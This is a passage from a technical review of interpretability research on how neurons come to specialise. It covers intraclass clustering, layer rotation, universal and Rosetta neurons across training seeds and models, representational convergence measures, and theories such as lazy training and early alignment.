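| Five hidden layers, learning rate divided by 27 | 15,000 | 84.07 | Absent in the first layers |

In the third row, dropout set each input entry to zero with 50% probability. Carbonnelle suggests this helps by creating difficult examples. In the fourth row, the network first trained on the same 30 patterns with the classes reassigned at random, then on the real task. The earlier labels were useless for the new task, but the neurons had already learned to distinguish the clusters.

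Accuracy and separation rise and fall together throughout the table. Carbonnelle changed the setups deliberately, so we can say the changes affected both. But none of the comparisons shows that better separation causes better accuracy, since each change could have affected accuracy in some other way. With 1,500 examples, the network has only about 50 per pattern and less chance to average out the noise. The network with five layers also used batch normalization and trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 400. With a very low learning rate, the first layers hardly learn anything.

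Pre-training comes closest to a causal test because it creates the separation before the real task begins. But pre-training also used all 15,000 inputs, while the comparison network received only 1,500. Pre-training on the same 1,500 would be fairer. An even better test would penalize a network for separating clusters of the same class, change nothing else, and check whether its accuracy falls.

In the five-layer network, some neurons in the early layers separated a single cluster from all the other examples, which the neurons in the one-layer network did not do. Carbonnelle suggests that this happens because derivative signs follow the class less closely in layers further from the output, so a neuron in an early layer can receive derivatives of different signs for different clusters of the same class.

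### Clusters inside real classes

Photographs do not come with known clusters, but many classes contain obvious subgroups. *Intraclass clustering* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2021) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 superclasses. The flower superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained networks on the superclass labels alone and measured how well the networks still told the subclasses apart.

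One of their four measures works on single neurons. For a given neuron and subclass, it compares the neuron's pre-activations on that subclass with those on the rest of the superclass:

selectivity = (mean on the subclass − mean on the rest) / (standard deviation on the subclass + standard deviation on the rest)

They averaged this over the 30 most selective neurons for each subclass, then took the median over all 100 subclasses. Another neuron-level measure, which needs no subclass labels, divides the standard deviation of a neuron's pre-activations within one class by their standard deviation over the whole dataset. A high value means the neuron spreads the class out. The remaining two measures apply similar ideas to whole layers.

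They then trained more than 500 networks, varying eight hyperparameters including the learning rate, batch size, dropout and depth. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy varied widely. To check whether a measure tracks test accuracy, they used the Kendall rank correlation. It is 1 if the measure ranks networks in the same order as test accuracy, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. They computed it separately for changes in each hyperparameter and averaged the results, so that a measure could not score well by tracking just one of them.

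For comparison, they tested four versions of sharpness, measured here by how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. It had been the most promising kind of measure in an earlier large study. These are the average coefficients:

| Networks and labels | Clustering measures | Sharpness measures |
|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
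| Residual networks, 100 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| VGG networks, 10 classes of CIFAR-10 | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.68 |

Residual networks and VGG are two families of convolutional networks. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer say the clustering measures outperformed the sharpness measures by a large margin in every case. That overstates the result for the VGG networks, where the weakest clustering measure scored 0.70 and the strongest sharpness measure 0.68. One version of sharpness was also much better at tracking the effect of batch size. Still, the overall result is strong for measures that were not designed by fitting them to test accuracy, although the researchers chose some details, such as using medians, because they worked slightly better.

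Very few neurons are needed. In networks with 1,920 to 2,880 neurons, using only the most selective neuron for each subclass still gave a coefficient of 0.69 on the superclass task. (In a convolutional layer, one filter applied across the whole image counts as one neuron.) Adding more neurons eventually lowered the coefficient, which suggests that only part of a network separates any given subclass.

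### The rocket neuron

The clearest case is a neuron that picks out rockets. In CIFAR-100, rockets share a superclass with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer took a network trained only on the superclass labels, with 82.31% test accuracy, and followed the neuron that was most selective for rockets at the end of training. During training, its pre-activations on rockets gradually moved away from those on the other vehicles, as if it had been trained to detect rockets.

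Rockets also had the highest selectivity of the 100 subclasses, and very few others came close. As a typical case, the researchers showed the neuron for rays (the fish), which had the median selectivity. It also separated rays from the rest of their superclass, but much less cleanly. A rocket probably resembles a tractor less than a ray resembles other fish, so the rocket neuron's clean separation may be due largely to the photographs.

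In the three networks Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer followed over time, the differences in clustering between good and bad generalizers appeared mostly early in training. Clustering also increased whenever training accuracy rose sharply. Neither finding identifies a mechanism, and they wrote in 2021 that it was still unknown. The work on SynthClust was an attempt to find it.

Carbonnelle acknowledges that the thesis's case for a causal link between clustering and generalization rests on "sophisticated correlation measures and informal arguments". Carbonnelle also warns that other datasets, architectures or training algorithms might give different or even contradictory results, especially for winner-take-most, which the thesis examines only in simple networks.

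### How much depends on the classes

Other groups have since tested whether networks separate subclasses that their training labels don't distinguish. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a residual network on the five labels. They then split each pair in two with a clustering algorithm that used only the activations in the network's last hidden layer. A linear classifier trained on the resulting labels identified the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

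Aeroplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues used the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100 instead, the separation was patchier. Bicycles were mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers merged the classes at random.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found the same on larger photographs from ImageNet. They grouped 52 classes into 13 superclasses, either by a natural hierarchy or at random. Clusters in the network's activations matched the original classes only weakly with the natural hierarchy, but much better with random groups. A network may learn just the features that the classes in a superclass share, but if they share none, it has to learn features for each class.

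SynthClust is an extreme case of random grouping. Its patterns do not overlap, so two clusters of the same class have no more in common than two clusters of different classes. This creates unusually strong pressure for neurons to specialize by cluster. We should expect weaker winner-take-most behavior on natural classes, where one neuron can often respond to several subclasses.

The structure also depends on architecture. Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in two families of networks but not in VGG, even though the VGG networks in the Louvain study gave some of the highest correlations. The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer, and in the Louvain study the spread within a class fell sharply near the output. Nguyen and Kornblith found less clustering in vision transformers than in residual networks of similar accuracy.

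Both studies confirm that networks often separate subclasses without labels. But because they measured whole layers, they can't show whether individual neurons specialize in subclasses, as the rocket neuron does, or whether the separation is spread over many neurons.

### How far the weights turn

If each neuron gradually takes on a role, some training runs might stop before the neurons have finished. A network with many neurons can fit its training examples even if most of them have changed very little. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, used the cosine distance from a layer's starting weights to measure how far this process has gone:

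rotation = 1 − (w₀·w) / (|w₀| |w|)

Here w₀ is the vector of all the layer's starting weights, w is the vector of its current weights, and the bars stand for the length of each vector. A value of 0 means that the direction has not changed, and 1 means that the two vectors are at right angles.

Their optimizer, Layca, sets this turning directly. It takes SGD's update, removes the part that would only lengthen or shorten the layer's weights, and scales the rest so that the weights turn by a chosen angle. It then restores their original length. On five image tasks, the researchers varied the angle and let some layers turn faster than others. Training accuracy was nearly always close to 100%, but test accuracy differed by up to 30 points. Networks usually generalized better the further their layers turned. In all five tasks, the best setting turned every layer by about two degrees per step at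 first, and nearly all the layers ended up at a rotation of 1.

Ordinary SGD rotated the layers unevenly and stopped short of 1, and its test accuracy was considerably lower than Layca's. With weight decay, the layers reached 1 and test accuracy matched Layca's. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also generalized worse until the researchers used Layca to control the layers' rotation.

This is better evidence than the clustering correlations because Layca lets researchers change the rotation deliberately. But changing the angle changes the whole course of training, so something else that depends on step size could still be responsible. A rotation of 1 shows only that the trained weights no longer resemble the starting weights. Random scrambling would also produce it, because two unrelated lists of many thousands of weights are almost always close to right angles. With SGD at very high learning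 rates, layers sometimes rotated a long way in a single step without improving the loss, and test accuracy got worse.

To see how rotation affects individual neurons, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 neurons on 10,000 handwritten digits. They trained it four times from the same starting weights, each time with a different learning rate. All four versions fitted the training digits perfectly, but those with more rotation generalized better. The researchers then drew the weights of five randomly chosen first-layer neurons as images. Each neuron showed much the same feature in all four versions, and the feature went from faint to distinct as rotation increased.

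That is what we would expect if the starting weights determine a neuron's role early on and later training only strengthens it, as in winner-take-most. But the comparison was made by eye on five neurons, and all four runs began from identical weights.

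## Do the same neurons appear when a network is trained again?

Changing the starting weights is a harder test of whether neurons recur than changing the learning rate. When researchers retrain a language model from new starting weights, only about 1% to 5% of its neurons have a close counterpart in the new copy, by a fairly strict test. Researchers can often tell what those neurons respond to. Estimates of how much else the two networks share depend heavily on the measure used.

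### Matching neurons by correlation

Since a neuron's number means nothing, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

ρ = mean[(a − ā)(b − b̄)] / (σₐσ_b)

Here a and b are the activations of the two neurons on the same input, ā and b̄ are their averages over all inputs, and σₐ and σ_b are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means one activation is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

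Suppose neuron A belongs to one network and B, C and D belong to another. On five inputs, they have these activations:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 0.99 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.12 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.68 |

B is clearly A's match, although its activations are about twice as large. Correlation ignores scale, which is useful because rescaling a ReLU neuron can leave the network's function unchanged. But two neurons can have a fairly high correlation and still respond differently, as A and D do. D responds as strongly to input 2 as to input 4, while A is inactive on input 2.

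With only five inputs and thousands of candidates, some neuron would match A well by luck. Millions of inputs solve that problem, but A may still correlate with almost any mixture of a layer's neurons if the whole layer responds to something common, such as the brightness of an image. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore also compared each neuron with random mixtures. They multiplied each layer's activations in the other network by a random matrix, found the mixture that correlated best with A, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best real neuron. If the best neuron has a correlation of 0.80 with A and the best mixture has 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.55.

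### Image networks from different seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made the first systematic test in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different seeds, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Some first-layer neurons had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but the worst-matched neuron had a correlation of only about 0.3 with its closest counterpart. The share of neurons without any match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

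Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so the researchers also tried mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about another. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

They also paired neurons one to one, so no two neurons could share a partner. Some neurons then ended up with a much worse partner. This could happen if one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, which leaves one face neuron without another face neuron to pair with.

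To look for structure shared by groups of neurons, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted it nearly as well as all 256 did. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough, with somewhat more error. They concluded that separately trained networks share small subspaces (sets of directions that a few neurons cover together) but divide them among neurons differently. The evidence comes from the two layers where single neurons also matched best. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with all the neurons.

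A less noticed result is that average activation varied a lot from neuron to neuron within a layer, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical in all four networks. This was true even though some individual neurons did not recur.

### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium, which differed only in their random seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. They matched every neuron in one copy with its closest counterpart in each of the other four, and called it universal if its excess correlation averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

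A neuron that had a good match in one copy usually had one in all of them, and the match was usually at a similar depth. Universal neurons also differ from the rest even within a single network. They have large weights and are inactive on most tokens but strongly active on a few. The pre-activations of other neurons are roughly Gaussian, as expected from a sum of many unrelated influences.

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests and sorted the neurons into families:

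| Family | What activates the neuron | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter, and more weakly words that begin with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
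| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada | Not reported |

Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron. The families partly reflect what is easy to test automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues say they left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

There are fewer distinct features than universal neurons, because many of these neurons have near-duplicates in their own network. For example, 105 respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But few of the near-duplicates have the same weights, so they may respond differently to rare inputs. They may also make independent errors that cancel when later layers add their outputs.

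The most regular pattern is in how neurons affect the model's output. Some neurons raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise probabilities became more common from about the middle of the network onward, but near the very end, neurons that lower them suddenly outnumbered them. This count included all neurons, most of which have no counterpart in the other copies. This is the weaker kind of predictability, in which the kinds of neuron and their rough numbers recur but individual neurons do not. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

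### When universal neurons appear, and whether they matter

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training, using 5 million tokens. At three thresholds of excess correlation, these percentages of neurons were universal:

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
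| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The threshold affects the share of universal neurons far more than the training step does. At 300,000 steps, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removes nearly four-fifths of the universal neurons. The figures are higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for the same type of model, perhaps because the two groups counted differently. Nandan and colleagues counted matches with each other copy separately and then averaged the shares, so a neuron with a counterpart in only one copy still raises the average.

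At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, was already 83% of its later value. This was the earliest checkpoint, so it comes too late to show when universal neurons first appear. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers.

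The researchers then silenced all the universal neurons and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. The change was large, especially when they silenced universal neurons in the first layer. They report that silencing all the other neurons instead barely changed the predictions.

That second result is hard to believe as stated. The other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and in Balogh's ablation, removing the MLP output of just the last layer made GPT-2 Small's predictions clearly worse. Both results could be right if universal neurons accounted for most of that layer's effect on predictions, or if the comparison silenced far fewer than all of the other neurons. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so silencing one removes a larger signal. For now, Nandan and colleagues have good evidence that universal neurons matter, but their evidence that the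 rest don't is poor. A fairer test would silence equal numbers of both kinds, matched by layer and weight size.

### Shared structure that matching misses

Two networks can have learned the same features even when few of their neurons are universal. Suppose both networks represent the same independent features, but each neuron in the first responds to one feature, while each neuron in the second adds up m features with equal weight. The correlation between a neuron in the first network and its best match in the second is 1/√m. With four features per neuron, this is 0.5, so no neuron would exceed a threshold of 0.5. Yet if the second network's mixtures are different enough, a weighted sum of its neurons can reproduce any neuron in the first exactly.

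*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports that neurons do not match better in wider layers, even though these leave more room for every feature to have its own neuron. The researchers made an image classifier up to 32 times as wide, and the average correlation between paired neurons stayed almost the same, far below 1. At all but the narrowest widths, neurons in two trained networks matched less well than neurons in two untrained ones. This may be because untrained neurons are all random sums of the same inputs, so the largest differences between images affect many of them in similar ways. Training would then move each network's neurons away from this common response.

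The same researchers made neurons match much better by copying the first two blocks of layers from a trained network into a second network, freezing them, and training the remaining layers from a new seed. This worked for both a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore seems to start in the early layers, and later neurons take on more similar roles when they receive identical inputs. However, both architectures have residual connections, which pass a block's output directly to later blocks, so some of the matching may carry over from the frozen blocks.

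Structure can also recur in networks without MLP neurons. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained four copies of a small language model made only of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. For many tokens in context, they measured how each of the 16 heads contributed to predicting the token, then drew a map for each copy that placed tokens with similar measurements close together. Word beginnings, numbers and spaces appeared in much the same regions of all four maps. The comparison between copies was mainly visual, and it considered the heads together rather than individually.

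### Different architectures and tasks

Some neurons have counterparts even in networks with different designs and different tasks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including classifiers, models that learn from images without labels, and image generators. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator and gave them to the other models. They correlated neurons' activations at every position in the images and kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches. After grouping neurons that responded alike, they typically found around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, these included the fish, the head and hand of the person in the picture, and the shading.

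The researchers also tested the matches by using them to control a generator. They gave one model a picture of a dog, recorded how its Rosetta neurons responded, and searched for a picture from a cat generator that activated the matching neurons in the same way. The resulting cats had the dog's pose. Accidental matches would be unlikely to transfer a pose, so this is better evidence than the correlations alone. The result shows that such neurons exist, but 50 concepts is very few for models of this size, and most neurons could be peculiar to their own network.

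Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of Rosetta neurons changes as models grow. They compared different families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion. Here each neuron had to be the other's single best match. The number of pairs followed a power law:

number of Rosetta neurons = c · N^α

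The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, models with ten times as many neurons have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had very few matching pairs, and the number of pairs did not grow systematically with size, so the matching method alone does not produce this power law.

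GPT-2 Medium might have a smaller percentage of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small because the percentage falls as the number of neurons grows. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third of its percentage of universal neurons.

### Why the shared fraction might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A neuron that mostly carries one feature is easy to match in another network, but one that mixes many features is hard to match because the other network is likely to mix them differently.

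They assume that the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s be the degree to which a feature has a neuron to itself. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times ln(1 + s), so each further increase in s helps less. The total amount of isolation has a limit proportional to N.

In the best allocation, a little more isolation brings the same benefit for every feature that already has some isolation. This benefit is r^(−β)/(1 + s), so 1 + s must be proportional to r^(−β). If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, then 1 + s = (r₀/r)^β. The sum of s over all features up to r₀ grows as r₀^β. Since this sum is proportional to N, r₀ is proportional to N^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to match grows at the same rate, which is slower than N.

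The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the researchers did not measure β separately, and the model would fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so the power law is only a weak test of the model. The model also predicts that features already isolated in a small network become better isolated in a larger one, and the researchers' measurements agree with this. In larger Pythia models, the effects of Rosetta neurons on the output were concentrated on fewer tokens, while those of other neurons stayed spread out. For vision models, the researchers used a language model to classify whether each neuron responded to a single visual feature, based on the 20 images that activated it most. As the vision models increased in size, more Rosetta neurons and fewer of the others were classified this way.

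One Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript code. The researchers used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They scored the selection by F1, which combines the share of JavaScript functions that were picked with the share of picked functions that were JavaScript, and is 1 for a perfect selection. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. Another neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, little better than a random selection. The gap is large, but it comes from a single pair of neurons.

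The model assumes, without showing, that gradient descent finds the best allocation. Dravid and colleagues call deriving this from the dynamics of training an important next step.

### Do whole layers converge?

Researchers can compare two networks without matching their neurons by checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that much of the evidence for this convergence depends on how similarity is measured.

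A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other. Wide layers score above zero even if their activations are unrelated random numbers, and the score rises with width if the number of inputs stays the same. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which inflates the results for deeper models because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

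Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs so that each image was paired with the wrong caption. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled pairs, including the search over layers, and used the results to set a threshold c that scores rarely exceed by chance. The corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if c is 0.4, but about 0.49 if c is 0.01.

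They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The next table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear version) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation. For each input, the mutual nearest neighbours measure takes the ten inputs that each network places closest and counts how many appear on both lists. Only about 1% would appear on both by chance, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They say the trend in the other measures largely disappears,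 although some of it seems to remain, given correlations of 0.45 and 0.39.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all pairs and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all the inputs by the set of links with the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links shared by two networks' trees. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with capability. The trend weakened for both trees and nearest neighbours when the lengths of the links had to agree too.

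Their tree captures less global structure than it seems to. It includes the shortest link from each input, so at least half of its links join an input to its nearest neighbour. Two networks could therefore share many links because they agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours. The finding about distances is more secure, since both groups reached it.

None of these measures shows whether individual neurons recur. Rotating a layer changes every neuron but leaves all the distances between inputs the same, so two networks could give every input the same neighbours without having a single matching neuron. Layers can therefore become more alike by these measures while the share of matching neurons falls.

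### Is SGD responsible?

Universal neurons don't require plain SGD, because engineers normally train language models such as GPT-2 with Adam. Specialization doesn't require random batches, since the neurons in Carbonnelle's experiments specialized in clusters even when each update used all the training examples. The noise from random batches could still affect what kinds of neuron develop.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied the common practice of starting training with a high learning rate and lowering it later. At the high rate, the training loss soon stops falling because the weights keep jumping between the sides of a valley in the loss. Yet networks that stayed in this phase longer generalized better. In one image classifier, test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the size and schedule of the learning rate.

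Their explanation begins with an exact result for the squared-error loss. SGD behaves like full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the labels, and the variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss. A high learning rate keeps the loss up, which keeps the noise strong.

Noise of this kind can shrink weights that the data do not constrain. Suppose each step either increases a weight by half or cuts it by half, with equal probability. The average change is zero, but one increase and one cut multiply the weight by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After many steps, the weight will almost certainly be close to zero.

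Earlier researchers had proved that similar noise removes unneeded inputs in a simple type of linear network. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that in general the noise shrinks the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and they report that experiments on increasingly complex networks support this. In a ReLU network, a hidden neuron's weights contribute to this gradient only on examples that activate the neuron, so shrinking the gradient favours neurons that are active on few examples. Universal neurons in GPT-2 are also rarely active, but that similarity is not evidence that the same noise produced them.

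Gradient noise might also produce duplicate neurons. If it makes two neurons identical, SGD cannot separate them again, and the layer effectively has one fewer neuron. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) argues that gradient noise draws SGD towards simpler subnetworks. Complete duplication seems rare in GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with the same weights.

Wilson's examples of networks that generalize well with randomly drawn weights don't show what the hidden neurons in those networks respond to. Researchers could compare these neurons with those of networks trained on the same data. If any pairs matched much more closely than the chance baseline, that would show that the data and architecture can produce those neurons without gradient descent.

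Few studies compare optimizers neuron by neuron. Davel and colleagues compared the on/off patterns of whole layers under different optimizers, but did not match individual neurons. A direct test would be to train three networks from the same starting weights on the same batches, one with SGD, one with Adam and one with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. If their neurons matched each other better than they matched neurons in networks trained from other seeds, the starting weights would matter more than the choice of optimizer.

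## Can mathematics say in advance what a neuron will learn?

If a neuron's starting weights largely decide its role, theorists should be able to work out the role from those weights without training the network. They can now do this in a few simple cases. Their proofs mostly assume tiny starting weights, a single hidden layer and artificial data, and several cover only the early part of training.

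### Lazy training

Lazy training is the easiest kind to predict. Chizat and colleagues named it in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) and showed that essentially any model can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

A model with a single weight w outputs α(w² − 1). It starts at w = 1, where it outputs 0, and the correct output is 1. If α = 30, the weight has to rise only to 1.0165, and a straight-line approximation to the model at w = 1 predicts 1.0167. If α = 0.1, the weight has to rise to 3.32, but the same approximation predicts 6.

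In lazy training, the whole network stays close to such an approximation. If θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. The neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another. With squared error and small steps, theorists can calculate the trained network's predictions from the kernel, the labels and the starting outputs.

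The drawback is that hidden neurons barely change. We can predict what each one will respond to only because it is almost exactly what the neuron responded to at its random start. In the experiment by Simon and colleagues, the 200 neurons gathered around three directions when the output was multiplied by 0.1. When it was multiplied by 30 instead, the loss still fell, but the neurons' weights hardly moved. They add that lazy models usually need far more examples than real networks do, although there is evidence that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose.

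### Linear networks learn in order of strength

Deep linear networks have no nonlinear function, but their layers remain coupled. In the smallest one, with output v·w·x, let a = v·w be the network's overall strength and s the strength that fits the data. If the two weights start equal and the steps are very small, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. At first a grows slowly because it is small, then it grows quickly, and it levels off as it approaches s.

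Saxe and colleagues showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that the learning dynamics of larger linear networks can split into many copies of this equation. Each copy describes one mode, which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and s measures how strongly the data link the two. The split is exact when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes.

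Solving the equation gives the time at which a mode is half learned:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Suppose two modes start at a₀ = 0.001, one with s = 4 and one with s = 1. The strong mode is half learned at about 1.04τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only 0.8% of its final strength. If both start at 0.0001 instead, the times become 1.32τ and 4.61τ, so smaller starting weights separate the stages more clearly.

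This predicts what a network learns first, but not which neurons learn it. Without a nonlinear function, the neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes, and a single mode may involve all of them. Linear networks are still useful as building blocks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theory of ReLU neurons that respond to mixtures of features, uses modules made from linear networks to calculate how training proceeds.

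### Early alignment

ReLU neurons do take on separate directions. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) gave the first general account of how this happens. They studied networks with one hidden layer and tiny starting weights, trained with very small steps. Under these conditions, the neurons first turn towards a few directions while the loss barely changes, and then grow and reduce the loss.

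The first stage is simple because the network's output is still almost zero. The error on each example is therefore just the label with its sign reversed, whatever the other neurons are doing. For squared error, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a follows

dw/dt = a · D(w) and da/dt = w · D(w)

where D(w) is the sum of yₖxₖ over the examples that activate the neuron, divided by the total number of examples n. Nothing in these equations refers to another neuron.

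The direction of w changes so as to increase

G(w) = w · D(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ · max(0, w·xₖ)

if a is positive, or to decrease it if a is negative. G measures the correlation between the neuron's output and the labels. Because turning depends on the ratio of a to the length of w, a neuron with tiny weights can turn as fast as one with large weights. Its size grows exponentially, but a tiny number multiplied by a hundred may still be tiny.

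The final directions, which Maennel and colleagues call extremal vectors, are the local maxima and minima of G among vectors of length 1. There are finitely many of them, and they depend on the data but not on the number of neurons. So with infinitesimal starting weights, training on a given dataset can produce only finitely many functions, however wide the network is. When the researchers trained 200 neurons on the five labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at equally spaced points, small starting weights usually gave a plain zigzag between the points, while larger ones gave an irregular curve.

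### Two inputs by hand

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, and the neuron has a positive outgoing weight. The signs of its two starting weights decide everything:

| Starting signs | Inputs that activate the neuron | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | Both | (1, 1) |
| +, − | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −, + | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −, − | Neither | None, because the neuron is dead |

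If the neuron starts at (0.003, 0.001), the two inputs increase its weights at the same rate, so the gap of 0.002 between them never changes. When the first weight reaches 0.1, the second is 0.098 and the direction is almost exactly diagonal. If the neuron starts at (0.003, −0.002), the second input never activates it. The second weight stays at −0.002 while the first grows, and when the first reaches 0.1, the neuron points about one degree away from (1, 0). With random starting weights, each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter.

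The table depends on the two inputs being exactly at right angles. If the second input is (0.1, 1) instead, the neuron that started at (0.003, −0.002) begins to respond to it once the first weight passes 0.02, and then turns towards the sum of the two inputs. Every neuron that isn't dead ends up pointing in that direction. If the second input is (−0.1, 1), the three directions remain separate. A small change in the data can therefore reduce the number of roles from three to one.

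The neurons also differ in their exponential growth rates. In the original example, the rate for diagonal neurons is about 1.4 times the rate for neurons that respond to one input, so while a diagonal neuron grows a thousandfold, the others grow about 130-fold. If all of them start small enough, the diagonal neurons fit both labels before the others contribute much, and the others stop growing once the errors are gone. The starting signs determine each neuron's direction, but a neuron with a clear direction can still contribute almost nothing to the output.

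### When alignment traps the network

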